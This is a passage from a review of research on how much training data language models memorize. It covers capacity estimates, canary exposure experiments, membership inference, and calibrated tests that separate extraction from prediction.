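| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and facts in biographies | About 2, or 1 with fewer exposures |
| Basareh and colleagues | The last item of each random fact | 2.0 to 2.2 for larger datasets |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | All tokens of random sequences, stored in an adapter | At least 2.0 for Qwen2.5-1.5B |
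| Song and Ye | One random label per example | About 0.8 |

Much of the spread probably comes from what the researchers counted and how they trained their models. A model trained on biographies uses some of its parameters for sentence patterns, which Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count. Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. Both make precise storage harder. Rounding the parameters after training can also reduce capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li lost almost nothing when they rounded to 8 bits each, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

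Basareh and colleagues also dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. In their experiments, the number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width, the length of the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. That result leaves out the embedding table, which stores one such list for every item in the vocabulary. Each person or place in their data had its own vocabulary item, so with the largest dataset the table made up 99% of all parameters. When they counted the table too, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, in line with the older rule. They did show that poor tuning can distort the estimates. When they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, as in some earlier work, the models needed far more parameters to learn the same facts.

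### When generalization overtakes memorization

Morris and colleagues link capacity to *double descent*, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again. As their training sets grew towards the models' capacity, performance on unseen text got worse. Once the training sets exceeded that capacity, performance improved quickly. They suggest that a model without room to store every example separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common. They say "grokking" begins at this point, though the word usually describes a model that fits its training data early and generalizes only much later.

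Song and Ye tested whether capacity alone determines when this delay occurs. They trained small models to do division modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around at the prime as hours do at twelve. For the prime 113, there were 6,328 training examples. Memorizing that many random answers takes about 43,000 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at their rate of 0.8 bits per parameter. If capacity alone determined when the delay occurs, models above that size would memorize first and generalize later.

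Many models with clearly enough capacity to memorize the answers still learned the rule straight away. A delay in learning the rule appeared consistently only in larger models, near the size at which models could memorize an equal number of random answers as fast as they could learn the rule. Across ten primes, the delay typically began in models with about a third fewer parameters than that.

A model memorizes more slowly when the data fill more of its capacity. According to the curve Song and Ye fitted, a model needs about 37 passes to memorize data that fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorize data that fill half. A larger model therefore memorizes the same data sooner. In these experiments, models generalized before they memorized when they could learn the rule faster than the answers.

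A training set that exceeds a model's capacity may push the model towards general patterns. But no general pattern predicts the random part of a key, so storing a particular key can still reduce the model's training loss.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, object to the claim that models memorize until they are full and then generalize. They invented a language with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence has six tokens, one from each category, in one of two permitted orders. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, and a model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorized none of the training sentences needs 20.9. If a model needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training sentence, the difference is therefore memorization.

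In all three models, surprise on training sentences and on unseen sentences first fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed there. In the larger two, surprise on training sentences then fell below 20.9 bits, while surprise on unseen sentences rose above it. These changes were strongest in the largest model.

The sizes of these models fit the capacity estimates surprisingly well. Leaving aside one category that combined freely with the rest, the training data contained half of the 100,000 possible combinations, and recording which half takes about 100,000 bits. The models' published dimensions imply roughly 2,000, 29,000 and 208,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 105,000 and 750,000 bits. The first was far too small to memorize the combinations, the second had barely enough room and the third had plenty.

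I don't think the two studies contradict each other as much as Wang and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues followed models through training, whereas Morris and colleagues mainly compared finished models trained on datasets of different sizes. A model can learn the grammar first and then, if it has room for the data, memorize so much that it gets worse at predicting new sentences, as the largest model in Wang and colleagues' study did.

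### Telling which texts were in the training data

Capacity also affects membership inference. Morris and colleagues used a simple test that labels a sequence as training data if its loss is below a cutoff. They scored the test with F1, which combines the share of flagged sequences that were in the training data with the share of training sequences that were flagged. In their setting, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

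In their scaling law, the score depends on the model's capacity divided by the number of training sequences. The score is close to 1 when capacity per sequence is high, and it falls along an S-shaped curve towards 0.5 as the dataset grows. They fitted the law to small models, then tested it by training models with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters on datasets sized to give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 if the law held.

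| Capacity per training sequence | Predicted F1 | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 74 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 300 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The law predicts the score well at the two ends but overestimates it in the middle, by 9 points for the smaller model. According to Morris and colleagues, it predicts a score of 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which they think includes all contemporary language models.

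That prediction applies to the average sequence and to a weak test. A single cutoff can't separate text that a model has seen from text that is easy to predict, so it will flag a common disclaimer the model hasn't seen and miss an unusual sentence it has. Hayes and colleagues used a stronger test, LiRA, which gives every text its own baseline. They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a data pool, so that about half of the models had seen any given text. They then checked whether the attacked model's loss on a text looked more like the losses of the models that had seen it or of those that hadn't.

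They report the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one, which is 50% for guessing. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained once on 20 tokens per parameter, this chance ranged from 55% to 70%. Repeated texts were easier to identify. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, the figure rose from 62% to 74%. Texts that came late in training were also easier to identify.

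Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked most likely to be training data for one model, 287 were not. Hayes and colleagues used longer texts and a different score, so their results don't directly refute the scaling law. They do show that when the simple test fails, that is poor evidence that a model has kept nothing. Tests are still improving, and *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) reports consistently better results than RMIA, an attack that can work with only one or two reference models.

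### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.64 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token if divided evenly. A 30-token key would then get 0.06 of its 210 bits, too little to help a thief.

But a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. The same 29 billion bits could hold 139 million complete keys, so a million keys would take up less than 1% of the capacity. Even by Song and Ye's much lower estimate, the model could hold 30 million keys. If the average is low, the model can't have memorized most of its training data, but it could still have memorized any particular secret.

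This calculation is a rough extrapolation. The random-string experiments stopped at 20 million parameters, and this model has 400 times as many. The count of keys also ignores the information needed to link each key to the file or person it belongs to. And a real model has to use the same parameters for language, facts and everything else. What fills it depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. Allen-Zhu and Li found that other data can crowd out useful knowledge. When they mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two, because the models learned which source was worth remembering.

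A model with room for a key won't necessarily memorize it either. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that verbatim memorization of text takes substantial repetition, and that apparent exceptions are often templates. However, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that large models can memorize a random binary sequence after seeing it once. Training on random sequences also reduced how many times a model had to see a new one to memorize it. If this carries over to ordinary training, a model that has seen many keys might need fewer exposures to memorize the next.

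Real collections also contain duplicates, which Morris and colleagues carefully removed. Arnold notes that near-duplicates account for most of the memorized content in large collections. The finding that extraction falls to the rate on unseen text applies to sequences that occur once, so it does not cover keys that developers have copied from file to file.

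## Planted secrets: what makes a model keep one example

A model with room for a million keys may not keep any of them. To find out what makes a model keep a particular string, researchers plant invented secrets in its training data, so they know how many copies it was trained on, when it was trained on them and which similar strings were left out. These experiments confirm that repetition matters a great deal. They also show that whether a model keeps a secret depends on the rest of the training data, including other secrets of the same kind.

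### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called a planted secret a *canary*, after the birds that warned coal miners of gas. A canary has a fixed format and a random part, as in "The random number is 281265017". They added this sentence to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. The model then scored every sentence with the same opening and any nine digits, a billion in all, and they ranked the sentences from least to most surprising. The *exposure* of a canary is

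exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one)

For a billion possibilities, the first term is 29.9. If the planted number had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 10 = 19.9, and in the middle of the ranking it would have been 1. The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was the maximum, 29.9.

Learning the format can't produce this result. A model that has learned to put nine digits after "The random number is" gives more probability to all billion possible sentences, which leaves their ranking unchanged. It may also give some digits more probability than others, but this is as likely to lower a random number's rank as to raise it. As with the random API key, an unseen number is very unlikely to score high by chance. The numbers that Carlini and colleagues could have planted but didn't therefore provide a *matched comparison*, in which similar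 unseen strings set the threshold for memorization.

Exposure depends on rank, so it can differ from the number of bits a model has retained. The model needed 14.6 bits to encode the planted sentence. A model that had learned only the format would need 29.9 bits on average for the digits alone, so this one had retained at least 15 bits. Exposure was at its maximum because the sentence with any other number took more bits to encode. The next lowest, at 18.6 bits, differed from the planted sentence by one digit.

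Greedy decoding would have missed the number because the model's most probable first digit was 0, not 2. Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that extends the most probable partial strings first. It found a similar nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

### How quickly a canary sticks

When the training data contained one copy of the canary, its exposure reached 3 after one pass and 8 after three passes. An exposure of 8 put it in the top 1/256 of the candidates. In another run, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model was best at predicting unseen text. Developers often stop training at that point to avoid overfitting, but this model had already memorized the canary by then.

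Weight decay and dropout make precise storage harder, but they didn't significantly reduce exposure, perhaps because one nine-digit number takes up so little room. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits left the canary extractable. Of the defences Carlini and colleagues tried, only differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example, eliminated the problem.

Their largest test found much less memorization. It used the model behind Google's Smart Compose, which was trained on billions of word sequences to suggest how to finish sentences in emails. Canaries made of random words showed no sign of memorization when they were as rare as one sequence in a billion. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to about 10, far too little for extraction. The small model was trained on its canary again with every pass through a tiny collection, whereas the copies in Smart Compose's training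 data were thinly spread.

### Biographies planted up to 256 times

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models closer to those that companies release. Their eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without planted text). The planted text includes book passages, chats, test questions and biographies of invented people. For most kinds of planted text, they randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together, the copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

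Each biography has nine attributes, including a name, nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, occupation, email address and random identifier. Wei and colleagues chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit the nationality, so some details help predict others. Even the models trained without the planted text could sometimes infer a nationality from a name.

The models with planted text also gave higher probabilities to biographies they had never seen than the models without it did, because they had learned the form from the planted biographies. Since this helps with unseen biographies too, any further advantage of the planted ones must come from retained content. The table gives the chance that a random planted biography has a lower loss than a random unseen one, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. If the models retained no content, this chance would be about 50%.

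| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 70% | 90% |
| 64 | 93% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

A single copy was almost undetectable with this test, although a more sensitive test raised the larger model's result from 54% to 57%. The number of copies that seems to matter also depends on the measure. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on that passage, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at 16 copies.

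With 16 copies and most of a biography as the prompt, the same model supplied the missing detail almost every time. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name. Success also varied by attribute:

- **Occupation** was the hardest to recover. Given only a name and nationality, the models picked the right occupation from ten candidates less than half the time, even after many copies. They picked most other attributes almost perfectly.
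- **Email addresses** were easy to recover with every kind of prompt. The larger model trained on 500 billion tokens picked the right address from 15 lookalikes 86% of the time when the biography had many copies.
- **Random identifiers** came last in each biography. The models could write them out after the full preceding text but never from the name alone.

Each identifier has 32 hexadecimal characters and can carry up to 128 bits, so a model that writes one out correctly must have retained it. When prompted with only a person's name, the models continued with a generic statement about that person. An auditor who tried only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that the identifiers were safe.

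### Dilution and order

With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens retained less of nearly every kind of planted text than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that a secret's frequency relative to the rest of the data determines the risk, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more training data. That works only if the added text doesn't contain the same secret. A web collection five times as large may contain five times as many copies of a widely shared key, in which case the key's relative frequency wouldn't fall.

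Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which concentrates the effect of each one. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) describes a model with about 600 million parameters fine-tuned on 155,844 questions and answers about people with similar biographies. After five passes through the data, the model answered all the sampled questions correctly.

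Memorization also depends on when the planted text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models, this time including the text during only part of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model retained more than if the copies had been spread throughout. Memorization rose while copies were still appearing and decayed after they stopped, so Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text early in training.

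The advice may not hold for fine-tuning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They planted 64 records, each with a made-up customer and a random four-digit code, and showed the model each record eight times. They varied the timing of these repetitions and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The table gives the median exposure, which can be at most 13.3 with 10,000 possible codes.

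| Learning rate | Copies in first fifth | Copies in middle fifth | Copies in last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Falling along a cosine curve | 8.8 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

With a constant learning rate, the last copies left the strongest trace, as in Hubble. With a falling rate, the last copies hardly changed the model, so the early ones were the most exposed. Hubble's learning rate also fell along a cosine curve, but only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late copies still had a strong effect. A developer who moves sensitive records to the start of fine-tuning could therefore make them easier to recover.

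The spacing between copies also matters. In an image-reading model trained on each code twice, exposure was higher when the two copies were 125 training steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart, even if the second copy came at the same stage of training.

### What rewording changes

Exact copies make it hard to tell whether a model has retained a string of text or the link between a person and a fact. Wei and colleagues trained two more models on biographies whose copies were each worded differently but gave the same facts. When given all but one detail of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always picked the missing detail from the candidates, while the one trained on reworded copies did so 89% of the time.

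When given only the name, however, the larger model trained on reworded biographies picked the right detail more often than the one trained on exact copies, when there were many copies. Rewording had weakened its memory of the exact text and strengthened the link between the name and the detail. A developer who paraphrases sensitive records to prevent word-for-word copying may make them easier to look up by name. The benefit to an attacker depended on model size and on the test, and the smaller model trained on reworded biographies couldn't write out the details at all.

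A test for verbatim copying can miss this kind of retention. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites 2026 work by Sander and colleagues in which the degree of verbatim memorization did not necessarily predict whether ordinary questions could extract the information.

Researchers can also use planted biographies to test whether developers can remove content after training and keep the form. Wei and colleagues tried three removal methods on half of the biographies that had appeared 256 times, aiming to make the model treat those as unseen while it still remembered the other half. None of the methods succeeded, and all of them also reduced performance on the biographies the model should have kept and on those it had never seen. This suggests that they had erased some of the shared form along with the content.

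### Test questions and the skill they test

Wei and colleagues also planted questions from standard tests, together with the answers. Here the form is the skill a test is supposed to measure, and the content is the answer to a particular question. One copy was enough to raise scores on planted questions from three tests of general knowledge and common sense, but the models improved little or not at all on other questions from the same tests.

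WinoGrande, a test of common sense, shows how narrow this learning can be. Each question involves working out what a word such as "it" refers to, and the questions come in pairs with nearly identical wording but opposite answers. After seeing one question of a pair, the models did worse on the other than on entirely new questions, apparently because they had attached the old answer to the familiar wording. Changing a planted question from a fill-in sentence to multiple choice, or the reverse, also made the models less accurate on it than on unseen questions.

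One of the planted tests was useless for measuring memorization. Many of its questions shared the same first sentence, and random assignment had put some of them in the training data and others in the comparison group. Models trained with the planted text answered more than half of the supposedly unseen questions correctly, while models trained without it answered almost none. The near-copies in the training data had helped the models answer the comparison questions, so an auditor comparing extraction rates would have underestimated how much the models had memorized.

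### How similar records expose a stored address

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. After each tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from random web pages and counted an address as extracted if it appeared in both the output and the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model had produced none of the addresses.

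Some addresses didn't appear in the output soon after the model saw them, but did after it had trained on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this *assisted memorization*, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization they found. To check whether any further training would have the same effect, they repeated the intervening training with fresh text, seven times for each of four such addresses. The address became extractable in only about 36% of these trials.

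Assisted memorization usually depended on training text that contained similar names. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases and repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text that matched the names in those addresses. Only 10 of the 177 addresses could still be extracted. A simple classifier could also predict which of several addresses with the same first name would become extractable, mostly from how many pairs of neighbouring tokens they shared with the recent training text.

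In a further experiment, they fine-tuned ten models from the same starting point, training the first on a tenth of the addresses, the second on two tenths, and so on. With random sampling, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half of them and 283 from the model trained on all of them. The increase came partly from the added addresses, but the earlier ones also became easier to extract. The model trained on all the addresses yielded about 7.5 times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone.

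Removing addresses also exposed others. Borkar and colleagues deleted all the extracted addresses, trained again, and reran the same prompts. It took four rounds before the prompts produced no more addresses. The later addresses had been nearly as predictable to the original model as those it had output, so they had probably been close to being extracted from the start.

Training a model on one person's email address can expose another's, because the model may learn to write addresses more often. Suppose a model writes an email address in one of every 1,000 outputs, and picks a particular stored address in one of every 100 of those cases. That address will appear once in 100,000 outputs. If more training on addresses makes the model write them ten times as often, it will appear once in 10,000 outputs, although the model's preference for that address over others hasn't changed. Learning the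 form has made the stored content more likely to appear, so the chance of a leak depends on both form and content, even though the definition separates them.

This mechanism may not explain all of the increase. Many Enron addresses follow the firm's naming rule, so a model will sometimes write a real address by inferring it from the rule, without having retained it. The count of extracted addresses doesn't distinguish inferred addresses from retained ones. Testing the model on a matched set of Enron addresses left out of the training data would show how many it can produce from the rule alone.

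Exposure avoids this problem because it compares the true secret with other possible secrets in the same format. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained image-reading models on screenshots with random codes such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP. They kept one group of codes fixed and varied whether the training data also contained other codes, repeated 8 or 16 times each. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the extra codes raised the median exposure of codes seen once from 4.1 to 7.0, and of codes seen twice from 10.0 to the maximum of 14.3. A stronger general tendency to write codes can't explain this, because it would make every candidate more likely. Training on other codes must have made the model better at picking out the right one.

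*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* similarly found that training on random sequences made new ones quicker to memorize. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found little interference when they compared models trained on all their planted text with models trained on only one category of it. But they tested for effects between different kinds of text, such as biographies and test questions, while the strong effects in the other studies were between records of the same kind.

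### Secrets the model can copy

Repetition doesn't always lead to memorization. In most of their experiments, Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the model a record with the code blanked out and trained it to write a reply that included the code. In others, they left the code visible, so the model could copy it.

With the code hidden, GPT-OSS-20B reached the maximum median exposure after 16 copies. With the code visible, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies, which is about chance level. When the researchers changed the code in a record after training, the model always copied the new one. It had learned to copy codes but retained almost nothing about which code belonged to which customer.

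The training loss explains the difference. When the code is in the prompt, a model that can copy already predicts it well, so storing it would barely reduce the loss. When the code is missing, the model can predict it only by storing it. Codes that the model had to decode first, for example from binary, generally fell between these two cases. The loss in these experiments covered only the reply, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary pretraining, where the model also learns to predict any secret in the prompt.

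The finding implies that partial redaction can be worse for privacy than none. If a developer blanks out a number in the customer's message but overlooks it in the reply, the model can no longer copy the number from the message and is more likely to memorize it.

### From planted to natural secrets

Carlini and colleagues also checked their method on secrets that nobody had planted. They trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees, looked for ten social security and credit card numbers, and could extract three. This shows that models can memorize unplanted secrets too, but each model was trained on only a few megabytes of text, so the result is weak evidence about the risk in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

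As with the planted copies, evidence from larger natural collections suggests that models reproduce repeated text more often. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how often models continued training passages correctly for 50 tokens. For the model Comma, the rate was 0.9% when the passage occurred once in the training data and 48.5% when it occurred at least ten times. However, only 26 of the 1,000 prompts were in the second group. Widely copied text is also often a template or a stock phrase, which may be easier to predict even without repetition. Wei and colleagues could rule out that explanation because they assigned the number of copies at random.

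Researchers who plant text must make sure that the model hasn't already seen it elsewhere. For an experiment with book excerpts, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used a separate model, trained only on the ordinary web text, to filter out excerpts that model had already memorized. A real person's details, unlike planted text, may also appear in several documents, in different words and beside related facts. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize passages from popular books better than passages from obscure ones, since people discuss popular books more. They found almost no difference, but discussion of a book seldom repeats its exact words, whereas a second document about a person may well repeat an address.

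The choice of canaries can also change the result of an audit. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' runs, where some canaries had up to 64 copies, a canary with two copies looked well memorized. In another run, where every canary had two copies, they did not look memorized at all. An auditor who plants many secrets to get precise figures may therefore raise the risk being measured, while one who plants only a few may miss a risk that thousands of similar real records create. Schwarzschild and colleagues say their results do not give the extraction risk for real private records. They consider random codes a reasonable stand-in for social security numbers, but less so for abstract facts about a person.

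Measuring exposure also requires a list of alternatives that were equally likely before the model saw the data. A random key's format determines that list. For a person's illness or a remark in a private email, researchers would have to choose the plausible alternatives themselves, and the measured exposure would depend on their choice.

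## Extraction from released models, and how to tell it from prediction

Researchers who study a released model often don't know exactly what it was trained on, unlike those who plant secrets in the training data, so they prompt the model and look for training text in its output. They have found millions of sequences from one model alone. But a model can also reproduce a passage because the passage is easy to predict. To tell extraction from prediction, Cooper and colleagues score similar text that the model can't have been trained on and count only what exceeds that baseline.

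### From GPT-2 to production chatbots

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) published the first extraction study of a large language model, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found memorized licences, code and other duplicated text, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* recounts. They also found many false positives, because GPT-2 gave high probabilities to text that any competent model can continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or repetitions of "I love you". They therefore used an early, informal baseline, keeping only outputs whose probability was unexpectedly high compared with a smaller model's or with how well an ordinary file compressor shrank them.

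Two years later, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of training passages that models complete word for word. The share grew with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. The effect of repetition fits the experiments with planted text. The other two trends are harder to interpret, because larger models and longer prompts also improve the prediction of text outside the training data.

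Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, found the effect of prompt length in three more recent models. They tested 50,000 passages of web text, and lengthening the prompt from 32 to 64 and then 128 tokens raised the probability of the true continuation each time. They also placed an unrelated or loosely related document before the prompt, as happens when a chatbot looks up documents to answer a question. The added document made passages harder to extract more often than easier, but some became extractable only with it, so a test that uses the bare prompt will miss them.

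Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) were the first to extract training data from a production model on a large scale, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They counted a training example as extractable if someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers confirmed matches by searching for the model's outputs in large collections of text that probably overlap with it. This method misses memorized text that isn't in those collections.

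A low extraction rate can still yield a large number of training sequences. In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), Cooper and Grimmelmann report that a billion tokens of output from the 65-billion-parameter Llama model contained 2,934,762 different 50-token sequences from training data, an extraction rate of 0.789%. They also cite an estimate that verbatim memorization takes up 0.1% of some models' parameters and 10% of others'.

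### The standard test and its probabilistic version

In the standard test, researchers take a passage from the training data, prompt the model with the first part and check whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. Each part is often 50 tokens long. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the shortest match the field accepts as extraction.

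A passage fails this test if even one token is wrong. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to 49 of the 50 correct tokens, but at the remaining position it gives the correct token 0.49 and a different token 0.51. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token there, so the passage fails. Yet a user who samples from the model will get the whole correct continuation about 30% of the time.

The probabilistic version records that 0.30 instead of a pass or a fail. Researchers don't have to sample to get it. They feed the true continuation to the model, read off the probability of each token and multiply. If the result is p, the chance of seeing the continuation at least once in n attempts is

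1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.30, the chance of producing the passage at least once in nine attempts is 96%. Passages that narrowly fail the greedy test therefore count as extractable after a few tries. For Pythia 2.8B and the Enron emails, Cooper and Grimmelmann cite an extraction rate of 1.3% with greedy decoding and a worst-case rate of 9.04% with the probabilistic measure. But some of the additional passages counted under a looser test may be merely predictable, so a baseline is more important.

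Both versions use prompts from the training data, which ordinary users seldom type. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* compared such prompts with everyday sentences that don't occur in the training data. With everyday sentences, at most 0.03% of outputs were full copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% for training prompts. But in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as with training prompts, or more. Most of it was duplicated licences, code and templates, which count as form more than content.

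### Why a match needs a control

A test for extraction needs a baseline of passages the model has never seen. In an extreme case, Cooper and colleagues gave the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B passages and asked it to repeat each one exactly. The model repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen, because it was copying from the prompt. A researcher who tested only the training passages might have mistaken this copying for a very high rate of extraction.

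A less contrived method can lead to the same error. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) searched for odd prompts that make a model output a given text, and counted the text as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the text. They report that the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take passed this test. Cooper and colleagues, using a slightly modified criterion, got Llama 2 13B to produce that line from a 14-token prompt. They also got it to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

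### The conformal test, step by step

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a *conformal test*, a statistical method based on ranks. The test uses two sets of passages: *candidates*, which the model saw in training or may have seen, and *controls*, which it can't have seen, even as near-copies. Researchers select both sets by the same rule, from the same kind of source and with the same length. They fix the prompts, decoding method and scoring method before they score either set. The score is usually the probability of the true continuation.

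Each candidate then gets a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

If the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate's score would be like one more draw from the controls. It would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined ranking, so it would be in the top tenth at most 10% of the time. This holds however the scores are distributed.

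Suppose there are 19 controls, and their three highest scores are 0.03, 0.008 and 0.002. The researchers accept a false-positive rate of 10%, so they will wrongly label at most one in ten unseen passages as memorized. Adding the candidate makes 20 scores to rank, and 10% of 20 is 2, so the candidate must rank in the top two to be called memorized. This means it must score above 0.008, the second-highest control score.

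| Candidate | Score | Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Memorized |
| B | 0.01 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Memorized |
| C | 0.005 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No claim |

Suppose the researchers test 200 training passages and 50 of them, or 25%, score above 0.008. Since 10% of unseen passages would also score that high, the *calibrated memorization rate* is 25% − 10% = 15%. This is an estimate for the whole set and doesn't identify which of the 50 passages the model has memorized.

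The p-value also doesn't reflect how far a score is from the threshold. Candidate A would get 0.05 whether it scored 0.4 or 0.031, although 0.4 is much better evidence. Cooper and colleagues therefore also report how many powers of ten separate a score from the threshold. With 19 controls, no p-value can be lower than 0.05, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. Even then, the rate is an average over all possible draws of controls. With 5,000 controls and a stated rate of 0.1%, the actual rate for a particular draw will usually be between 0.03% and 0.2%.

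A candidate that falls short may still be memorized, so the calibrated rate is a lower limit on what the model has retained.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt had 50 tokens. The first two rows of the table show results for greedy decoding, and the last two use the probability of the continuation under sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.

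| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Calibrated memorization rate at that threshold | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, correct completions of unseen text account for about 24% of what looks like extraction. At 50 tokens, they account for almost none. The model completed only one control at that length, and that control turned out to contain older text from the training data, so even the near-zero figure is too high.

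The calibrated rates show more memorization of long continuations than of short ones, although the raw rate is ten times higher for short ones. Some unseen 10-token continuations are so predictable that the model must be almost certain of a training continuation before we can distinguish memorization from prediction. An unseen 50-token continuation almost never reaches a probability of one in 100,000, so a training continuation that does is probably memorized. Only 0.74% of passages passed the greedy test, so most of the passages counted in the 2.64% would have failed it.

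The result depends on the quality of the controls. A careful search found 12 controls that contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest false-positive rate, 0.02%, removing them raised the calibrated rate for 50 tokens from 0.44% to 3.06%, because a few memorized controls had pushed the threshold up. Controls that differ from the training passages in other ways can cause the opposite error. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict than earlier ones because they contain new names and events, for example, the threshold will be too low and some predictable training passages will look memorized.

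The controls also help with the question of model size that the 2023 study left open. Cooper and colleagues scored the same candidates with three OLMo 2 models and gave each model its own threshold, which removes larger models' advantage on unseen text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate rose from 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 9.1% for 13 billion and 11.4% for 32 billion. So larger models do retain more, although at the strictest false-positive rate, 0.1%, the two larger models tied at 3.7%.

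### Memorized text that nobody could sample

For a single document there is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues use a simpler comparison, which they call a census. They paired four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. In each book, they scored every overlapping stretch of 50 tokens, given the 50 tokens before it. They rounded up the highest score in the later book and used it as the threshold for the earlier one. Before setting the threshold, they had to remove quotations. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the model's training data.

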